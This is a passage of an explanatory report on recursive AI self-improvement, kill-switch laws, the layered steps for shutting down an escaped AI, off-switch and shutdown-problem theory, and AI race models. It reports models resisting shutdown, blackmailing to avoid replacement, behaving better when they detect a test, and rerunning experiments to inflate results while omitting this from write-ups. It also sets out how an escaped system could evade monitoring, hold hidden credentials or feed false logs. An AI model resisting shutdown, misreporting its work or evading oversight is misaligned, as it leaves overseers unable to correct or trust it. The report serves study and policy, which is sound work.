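The growth rate of C is then proportional to S/C, or C^(r−1). S doubles when C grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), which multiplies the growth rate by 2^((r−1)/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling, compared with the first | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
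| 0.8 | About 19% longer | 4.8 times as long | About 12 years |
| 1.0 | The same | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | About 11% shorter | About a third as long | About 3 years |

When r is 1.2, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings in less than five years, which is impossible, so r must fall at some point. The table also shows where the reactor comparison fails. A chain reaction dies out when k is below 1, but software keeps improving when r is below 1, only more slowly. At r = 0.8, software still doubles ten times in about 12 years, which makes it about a thousand times better. A finding that r is below 1 would therefore be evidence against an explosion, but not much evidence about whether AI will become dangerous.

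### What researchers estimate

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought simulated what would happen once AI had fully automated AI research. They started r at values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, a range wide enough to include both a fizzle and an explosion. They then had r fall as software approached its limits. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

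In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated the current feedback, while people still do much of the research. They used an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Research inputs, such as staff and chips for experiments, had also roughly tripled each year. If software efficiency and research inputs grow at the same rate, r is 1, which is on the boundary.

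Cunningham and colleagues then measured two links that the simple formula assumes. The first is between software efficiency and capability. They estimate that each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many benchmarks. The second is between capability and research productivity. Each point has to raise productivity by at least 15 per cent for the acceleration to sustain itself. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Engineers at the company reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which comes to about 9 per cent per point. The researchers think the engineers very likely overestimated. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

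This conclusion depends on uncertain estimates. They also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. If inputs still triple, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they calculated. Inputs may also have grown much faster recently, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Only the companies have the figures needed to settle this. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

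### Brakes that the formula leaves out

The simple formula leaves out compute. Some researchers think that most advances in AI algorithms pay off only when developers also use more compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise capability proportionally until A reaches T, after which capability rises only if developers build more data centres to increase T.

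Experiments also use compute. By one estimate, OpenAI spent about 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to use them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fitted two economic models to data on four leading AI developers from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far researchers can make up for scarce compute. In one model, researchers could largely replace compute, but in the other, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, they could not. The evidence therefore does not settle whether a shortage of compute would stop an intelligence explosion.

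AI also helps more with some parts of research than with others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by only 49.5%, so efficiency does not quite double. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, especially where results are easy to check.

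A dispute over Anthropic's code shows how hard it is to detect such a bottleneck from outside. The company reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In July 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa argued that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers get done, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions. If coding had taken half of researchers' time and the other half were a strict bottleneck, they could use at most twice as much code as before, however easy it became to produce. An eightfold rise suggests either that the bottleneck is looser than that or that much of the new code is not very valuable. One person who replied to Kwa reported the second possibility on their own team, which tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

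### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

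The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Readers cannot judge for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

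A doubling of speed does not by itself show that AI is improving AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a 90 per cent acceleration in its own index around April 2024, when AI did far less of the research. That acceleration coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR's case therefore depends on the judgement that AI caused most of the recent speed-up, a judgement based largely on non-public evidence. Even if that judgement is correct, AI could have made research faster once without making each later gain easier than the last.

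Epoch AI tested how well AI can do such research on its own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which two leading models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had not seen the human paper and had no internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of processor time to come up with ideas, write code and run experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after the researchers allowed for its slower training. It seems to have copied older methods. Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

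Newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, did better but still could not match the human method. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as having them. However, they report on only one human method, selected because it had worked. Most human researchers who spent 3,000 processor hours on their own idea would not match it either.

AI systems do research much better when a score defines success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, and measured the results with public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. AI systems do less well on ordinary research work that people grade by hand. *We tried to automate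 Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks from Epoch's own work, such as planning research projects, and the best model averaged 65 per cent.

These results are compatible with METR's. Much of AI development consists of raising a score that a computer can check, and a company could double its pace by automating that part while people still chose the direction. How long the faster pace lasts depends on how much of AI research is this kind of work. Such work may run out of easy gains, or it may produce models that are better at everything else.

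### Fast progress and loss of control

People easily confuse two meanings of "runaway". The word can describe something that keeps speeding up, such as a runaway reaction, or something that has stopped obeying, such as a runaway horse. Someone who calls AI development a runaway process may mean that it is accelerating, that people have lost control of the systems, or both.

Accelerating AI research and loss of control can each happen without the other. A company could double the speed of its research every year while every model did what its developers intended. Loss of control means that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, which could happen even if the system never improved. In the invented incident where a model reaches the internet on a Friday night, the model needs only a gap in the network and enough skill to rent a machine.

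Epoch's test produced a small control problem without an explosion. When the two models, Sol and Fable 5, could not make progress, they reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. This is far from a loss of control, but it happened even though the models were not accelerating anything.

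Faster progress still makes control harder because people have less time to test each model and build safeguards before the next one arrives. If AI systems also do more of the research, people have to rely on reports like those two write-ups to decide whether the next model is safe.

### What a reactor operator would recommend

Someone who takes the reactor comparison seriously would want alarms that go off well before the danger point, a way to slow the growth, and a way to stop it quickly. All three have counterparts in AI, but each works differently than in a reactor.

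Alarms based only on the speed of progress could sound too late, or when there is no runaway reaction. In Burtsev's model, a process that has just passed the critical point looks like ordinary fast progress, and ordinary fast progress can look like an explosion. It would be better to track how much each gain in capability adds to research productivity. Alarms inside each company may also miss feedback between companies. For example, if two developers each have a recursive reproduction number of 0.7, and each also picks up improvements from the other that add 0.4, neither would reach 1 alone, but together they would reach 1.1.

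Anthropic's experience shows how much the choice of threshold matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company publicly said AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

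When estimates are this close to the line, a threshold that also counts expected acceleration would be closer to what a reactor operator would want, because it can take effect before the growth occurs. OpenAI also has a threshold for AI self-improvement, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the models released in July had not reached it.

Slowing the growth is more complicated than it is in a reactor, where control rods reduce k directly. In Burtsev's simplest model, less compute slows progress but leaves the reproduction number unchanged, so a self-amplifying process would keep amplifying, but more slowly. To reduce the number, a company would have to limit how much AI contributes to its research. But if better algorithms help only with more compute, a limit on compute could end the acceleration. Regulators could also require several months of testing before a company uses a new model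 for research, which would lengthen the delay and limit the speed of amplification. All of these measures would slow a company down, which it may be unwilling to accept while its rivals carry on.

If the only problem is accelerating research, the stop does not have to be as fast as a reactor's. Even at r = 1.2, with a first doubling of six months, the tenth doubling takes about two months, so a company that could halt its training runs and AI researchers within a few days would lose little by the delay. But halting research leaves the software as capable as it was, and anyone who has it can start again, whereas control rods make a reaction die down. A model that has escaped its developers' control requires a faster and different response. In the Friday-night incident, eleven hours was already too long, and halting the company's research would not have affected the rented machine.

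## Kill switches and what shutting down an AI system requires

In 2026, lawmakers in the United States and Britain proposed laws that would let a government order an AI system to stop. Some of them were thinking of a runaway process. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, said such a power would be a "vital safety net" for halting a "runaway system", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. A law can authorize the order, but whether the system stops depends on where it is running, who notices the problem and how the system responds.

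### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill applies only to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. It covers a company only if the company operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Covered companies would need the technical ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off users and shut the whole system down.

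The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to find that one of four things had happened outside structured testing:

- Somebody or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
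- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The last item is much broader than the usual meaning of loss of control, which requires human oversight to fail. A coding agent that tampers with its own tests to get a passing score is pursuing an unintended goal, even if its user corrects it a minute later. The power is also narrower in one respect than its sponsors suggest. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu, describes orders against systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill allows an order only after an incident has occurred. This may not delay an order much, since concealment counts as an incident even if nobody has been hurt.

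A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could turn to a federal appeals court. Defying an order would bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company that earns more than this from one model might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to switch the model off. The Attorney General could then ask a court to intervene.

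The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Two days earlier, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during structured testing and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The model in the invented Friday-night incident was still in training, so it would also fall outside the bill. Homeland Security could narrow this gap, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

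In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, newly elected to House Democrats' fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Britain refuses and California reconsiders

In Britain, members of both houses of Parliament tried to add a shutdown power to a cyber security bill. Labour MP Alex Sobel's version, published by the campaign group ControlAI as *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems or entire data centres in an emergency. The government opposed the idea on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*. It argued that blocking access in Britain would not stop people elsewhere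 from developing or misusing the same models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought a British switch would do little against superintelligences built in the United States, according to a BBC report reposted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

Both objections are reasonable if the danger comes from a foreign model that people in Britain can do without. They are less convincing if the dangerous system is running in a British data centre, because only the British government would have the power to close the building.

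In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which, as Legal Dive reported, would have required companies to be able to shut down their AI quickly. The bill defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a model and the operation of every copy and derivative that the developer controlled, so copies on other people's machines were exempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

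Two years later, after a summer of incidents with rogue AI agents, Newsom returned to the idea. On 18 September he issued executive order N-9-26, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The order gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend emergency shutoffs for frontier models, according to *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (Mills, 2026). It also asked them how to place independent verifiers inside AI companies. Five days later, in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), his office named experts to advise on the work. They included Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight*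 (2026). Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November and promoted the kill switch among them, LAist reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The recommendations are not law, and the order does not require any company to build a kill switch.

### From monitoring to the power grid

These proposals mostly concern who may decide to stop a system. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, asked what would happen after the decision. They concluded that if the United States had to stop an escaped AI system tomorrow by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. They arrange the possible responses as a ladder, on which each step is costlier and less precise than the one before:

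1. **Detection and monitoring.** The developer, or the company using the model, notices that something is wrong. This fails if the system hides its activity or nobody is watching closely enough.
2. **Voluntary disconnection.** The developer or a cloud provider cuts the system's network connections and cancels its passwords and access tokens. This fails if the system has credentials that no human knows about.
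3. **Shutdown of the model.** The developer stops running it. Copies may already be running on machines that the developer does not control.
4. **Shutdown of the facility.** The operator of the data centre turns off the machines. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time.
5. **Compelled disconnection from the network.** Officials order internet carriers and exchanges to isolate the site. They would have to reach many private companies, a single missed connection could defeat the effort, and the legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both.
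6. **Disconnection from the grid.** A utility cuts the power. The site may have its own backup supply, or the system may be using computers abroad.

Colgan and colleagues report signs that AI agents in tests may be able to evade monitoring. They also report that agents have already obtained and used credentials their operators didn't know about. The first two steps are therefore in some doubt.

The House bill mainly covers the second and third steps, because it requires companies to be able to cut off users and stop the model. Sobel's amendment would have covered the fourth. In the Friday-night incident, the cloud provider could have switched off the rented machine in minutes if someone had called and persuaded it to. For an escape like this, a list of emergency contacts at cloud companies might be more useful than a plan for the power grid.

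Colgan and colleagues argue that failures among the six steps would not be independent, because a capable system could cause several of them itself. It might deceive the people who would order a shutdown, send them false monitoring data or compromise the computers that carry out the order. If each of the first five steps failed one time in ten and the failures were independent, all five would fail together only once in 100,000 emergencies. That calculation is reasonable for accidents but greatly overstates the protection against an adversary.

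### What a reactor shutdown depends on

Reactor operators can rely on an emergency shutdown because the reaction takes place at one known site, instruments give a clear alarm, and the reaction cannot influence the control rods that stop it. The disruption is also tolerable, since other power stations can usually make up for the lost output while engineers investigate a false alarm.

Engineers have also made stopping the default in many reactors, where electromagnets hold the control rods above the core and a power cut makes them fall in. Data centres, by contrast, have batteries and generators to keep them running through a power cut. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power did this after data centres lost their grid connection. An AI system could be made to fail safely if its chips needed regular permission to keep running, but companies would have to accept the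 risk of losing service whenever the permission failed to arrive.

A reactor can remain dangerous after a successful shutdown. At Fukushima in 2011, the control rods stopped the chain reactions soon after the earthquake, but three cores melted because the radioactive material in the fuel kept producing heat after the tsunami had disabled the cooling. An AI system that has spent weeks inside other organisations' networks could similarly leave behind stolen passwords, altered software and new accounts. Shutting the system down would stop it from using them, but other people still could.

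### Finding the right building

Investigators can fairly easily find where a company trains a frontier model. Finding where someone is running a copy is much harder, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it.

A rough calculation shows the difference. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, and learns from 20 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

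6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

A chip that performs 9 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need more than 4,000 years to do this training, so the developer spreads the work over about 15,000 chips for 100 days. After training, producing a token takes only about two operations per parameter, and the operator mainly needs enough memory to hold the weights. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. A single server with eight 192-gigabyte chips can hold them, so the cluster that trained the model could run about 1,900 copies.

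The cluster that trained the system draws tens of megawatts and may be visible from space. The server that runs it draws about as much power as two home chargers for electric cars and looks like thousands of others. Colgan and colleagues point out that many more places could run such a system than could have trained it, and that these places are smaller and harder to spot. Officials who cut the power to the whole building would also cut off its other customers, which might include a hospital. Network traffic and payment records would probably be better clues than electricity use, though a system using a legitimate customer's account would be hard to distinguish from that customer.

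Some escaped systems could still be found. A single copy can do only so much at once, and running thousands of copies would require thousands of servers, which someone would have to supply and would expect to be paid for. An escaped system is therefore hardest to find while it is still small, which is also when it would be easiest to shut down.

Colgan and colleagues consider a power cut most useful in an intermediate case. In their example, a medium-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, demands money disguised as consulting fees and gives the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted model and cannot switch it off. But officials can locate the hardware, and cutting its power could work if the agent cannot re-establish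 itself elsewhere faster than they can act.

### Noticing in time

A reactor's alarm is harder to copy for AI than its shutdown switch. A reactor's instruments measure neutrons and heat, and engineers agree in advance on the readings that trigger a shutdown. No comparable instrument measures loss of control over an AI system, and the system itself may produce the logs that people rely on.

RAND, a research organisation that advises governments, published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* in 2025. In it, Elika Somani, Anjay Friedman, Henry Wu and colleagues argued that companies and governments need to agree before an emergency on what counts as a warning sign, who has to tell whom, and how to contain the system. The House bill would help somewhat by defining an incident, but it gives a company 15 days to report one after becoming aware of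 it.

Even a very fast kill switch would not make up for noticing a problem late. Suppose a company could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Sending 1,000 gigabytes of weights over a connection that carries ten gigabits a second takes more than 13 minutes, so an order given at the very beginning would stop the transfer when it was about 4 per cent complete. But the invented company took eleven hours to notice a problem, and in that time the same connection could carry the weights almost 50 times. Noticing the problem an hour earlier would help far more than making the switch even faster.

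### The off-switch game

Unlike a chain reaction, an AI system might have a reason to resist being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell used game theory to work out when it would. In their model, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot can only estimate it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person what it intends and wait. If it waits, the person can either let it proceed or switch it off. Switching the robot off is worth 0.

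Acting at once is worth the average of the robot's guesses, E[U]. If the robot waits, a rational person allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This can never be worse than the robot's best choice on its own:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the robot assigns a 60 per cent chance to the action being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because the person will prevent the action if it is bad, making that outcome worth 0 instead of −10. The robot leaves the switch alone because its goal is to do what the person wants and it is uncertain what that is.

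The result depends on how well the person judges. If the person decides correctly with probability q, and the robot assigns probability p, above one half, to the action being good, then with equal amounts at stake on both sides, waiting for the person is worthwhile only if q is at least p. A robot that is 95 per cent sure its action is good would override a person who is right 90 per cent of the time. That would be sensible if the robot's confidence were justified, but if a flaw in training has made it overconfident, it will resist the switch in the cases people installed it for.

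Later work has found further limits. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2018) showed that if designers make mistakes in describing what people might want, a system can become certain of a wrong account of what they want and stop deferring to them. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Andrew Garber and colleagues, 2024) considered an AI that knows things the person does not, as real AI systems often do about the details of their tasks. Even when the person was perfectly rational and the AI shared the person's goals, the AI sometimes did better by preventing the person from switching it off.

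### The shutdown problem

The robot in the off-switch game wants what the person wants, but *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, asks how to build an agent that accepts shutdown even if its goals are wrong. A simple example shows why this is difficult. An agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if someone shuts it down first, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening. Disabling the switch loses it 1 point. The agent can therefore expect 9 points if it disables the switch and 8 if it doesn't. It disables the switch because it can't finish the task once it has been shut down, not because it fears death or wants power.

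Designers can compensate an agent for being shut down. Suppose it would earn 10 points by continuing to run. If it gets 12 for being shut down, it may misbehave on purpose so that someone presses the button. If it gets exactly 10, it has no reason to influence the button. Slightly less than 10 also works if the agent loses enough points by tampering. If tampering loses it 1 point, any compensation above 5 and up to 10 is enough, but if tampering loses it only 0.1 points, the compensation has to be above 9.5. Designers therefore have to set the compensation more precisely when the agent can interfere with the switch more easily.

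Soares and colleagues also found a problem with perfect indifference. An agent that is indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button has no reason to repair the button if it breaks, or to make sure that any new agent it builds has one.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) that agents whose preferences meet a few reasonable-looking conditions will often try to get the shutdown button pressed or keep it from being pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to keep control of the button. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent still prefers doing a task well to doing it badly, but it has no preference between a long run and a short one, so it would not give anything up to prevent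 a shutdown. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents in small simulated worlds to behave this way. It is much harder to say whether the approach works for large language models, partly because it is unclear whether these models have stable preferences at all.

### Do models resist shutdown?

In 2025 researchers began to find AI models resisting shutdown in experiments. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple problems and told them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish reported the results in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Several leading models sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when explicitly told to allow it. In some versions of the experiment, one model did so in up to 97 per cent of runs. The rate depended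 heavily on the wording of the prompt and rose when the prompt suggested that the model would never run again.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they repeated the test but told the models clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. The models they tested always complied. Palisade later tried clearer instructions and reported that some models, including Grok 4, still sometimes interfered with the shutdown.

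Rajamanoharan and Nanda make a good case against reading a survival instinct into these results. But resisting shutdown to finish a task is not reassuring either. Work on the shutdown problem predicts it, since an agent with a job to finish has a reason to stay on. If a clear instruction removes the behaviour, operators have an easy remedy for ordinary use. The instruction would not help much if a system had stopped following instructions, and kill switches are meant for that situation.

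A second dispute is about whether these tests are realistic. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed 16 models in a fictional company, where some learned that they were about to be replaced. Models from every developer tested sometimes turned to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, to avoid replacement. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute criticised this whole line of research for relying on anecdotes, lacking proper controls and often describing models in human terms. They compared it to studies in the 1960s and 1970s in which enthusiastic researchers thought they had taught apes language.

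In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, compared with 7 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. A model that behaves better when it identifies a test may make a laboratory look safer than it is. The difference is hard to interpret, however, because the statements may not reflect what determined the model's behaviour. All of these models are more than a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The experiments show that a developer cannot assume a model will cooperate and should build the switch where the model cannot access it.

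### What a shutdown costs, and who decides

The United States has already carried out something close to a national AI shutdown. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access to both models for everyone. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the company said the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. The department lifted the controls later that month.

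Supporters of a kill switch can cite this as proof that one works on a model that a company runs on its own servers. It also required little new engineering, since a company that sells access to a model can stop selling it. For moderately dangerous systems on known hardware, which Colgan and colleagues regard as the best case for a shutdown, a legal duty to keep this ability would be a small burden and might prevent great harm. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the House bill, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that no current law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that escapes human control. Congressman Ted Lieu (2026) argued in August that the matter was urgent because advanced models were already hacking other companies.

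Critics see the June order as a warning. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) similarly argue that the new proposals leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what gets shut down and when a shutdown is justified. The House bill addresses some of these objections by naming the official who decides, listing the incidents that justify a shutdown and allowing an appeal. But its definition of loss of control is so broad that an administration could probably find a qualifying incident at any company it wanted to punish, and the company would have to stay offline while it appealed.

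Shutting down an AI system can also cause damage. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, takes this argument furthest. Even if the headline overstates the danger, the potential damage grows as hospitals, banks and utilities come to depend on a few models. An attacker with access to the switch could cause an outage on purpose, and officials who feared an outage might hesitate in a real emergency. The bill requires Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. It also suggests less drastic steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. A false alarm would do less damage with these steps, so officials could take them on weaker evidence.

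*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Michael Vermeer of RAND, examines three ways to fight a rogue AI that has spread around the world. Governments could set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth to destroy electronics, shut down the global internet, or release specialised software to hunt the AI. The first two would cause enormous harm to people, and the third might create another system that nobody could control. Vermeer found that governments could not count on any of the three to work.

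False confidence is harder to measure. A country with a kill-switch law might take more risks with AI or neglect monitoring because officials assume they can always turn a system off. No one has shown that this happens, and a law could also have the opposite effect by forcing companies to find out where their models are running. Regular drills would help show whether officials can rely on a switch. Nuclear operators test their shutdown systems on a schedule, whereas the House bill would require companies to have a switch but does not itself require them to test it before an emergency.

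## What game theory says about a race to build AI

A company that can shut down its AI may still refuse while a rival carries on. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when refusing makes sense and when both rivals would rather stop. Which of these applies depends largely on the kind of race they are in.

### Three situations that people call a race

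Many people think of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most work, as the prize at the finish line of a race that only one competitor can win. In such a race, a competitor who stops gives up the prize, and an agreement to stop is fragile because whoever breaks it may win before anyone can respond.

An arms build-up driven by mutual fear has no finish line. Each country arms because it fears the other's weapons, and its own weapons then frighten the other. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. Neither side has to want victory, so both may be glad to stop if each can be sure the other has stopped. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so fear of a rival's AI may be hard to calm.

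Companies in ordinary commercial competition earn money throughout. A company that pauses loses customers but can win some of them back, and a government can remove most of the disadvantage by imposing the same pause on every company.

AI developers may be in all three situations at once. They compete for customers, their governments worry about each other's armed forces, and some of their leaders expect one developer to win decisively. People who call this "a race" rarely say which situation they mean, although an agreement that would work among companies competing for customers might collapse when a decisive win seems close.

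### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

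Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and both know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore prefers to overtake if

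s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e

The leader cannot go above Δ/e without provoking the follower, so it settles at that level, or at 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If the enmity falls to 0.4, the leader's safety level rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, compared with 0.36 for letting the leader win. Halving the enmity raises the leader's safety level as much as doubling the lead does.

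Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. More surprisingly, information can also make it more dangerous. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams with an enmity of 1 whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
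|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know where they stand can be more tempted to cut corners, because two teams that know they are close can both see that it would decide who wins. A team that has no idea where it stands cannot tell. But if enmity is low and capability has little effect on who wins, the race can be safer when everyone's capability is public than when teams know only their own. If teams know only their own capability and it matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams then cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

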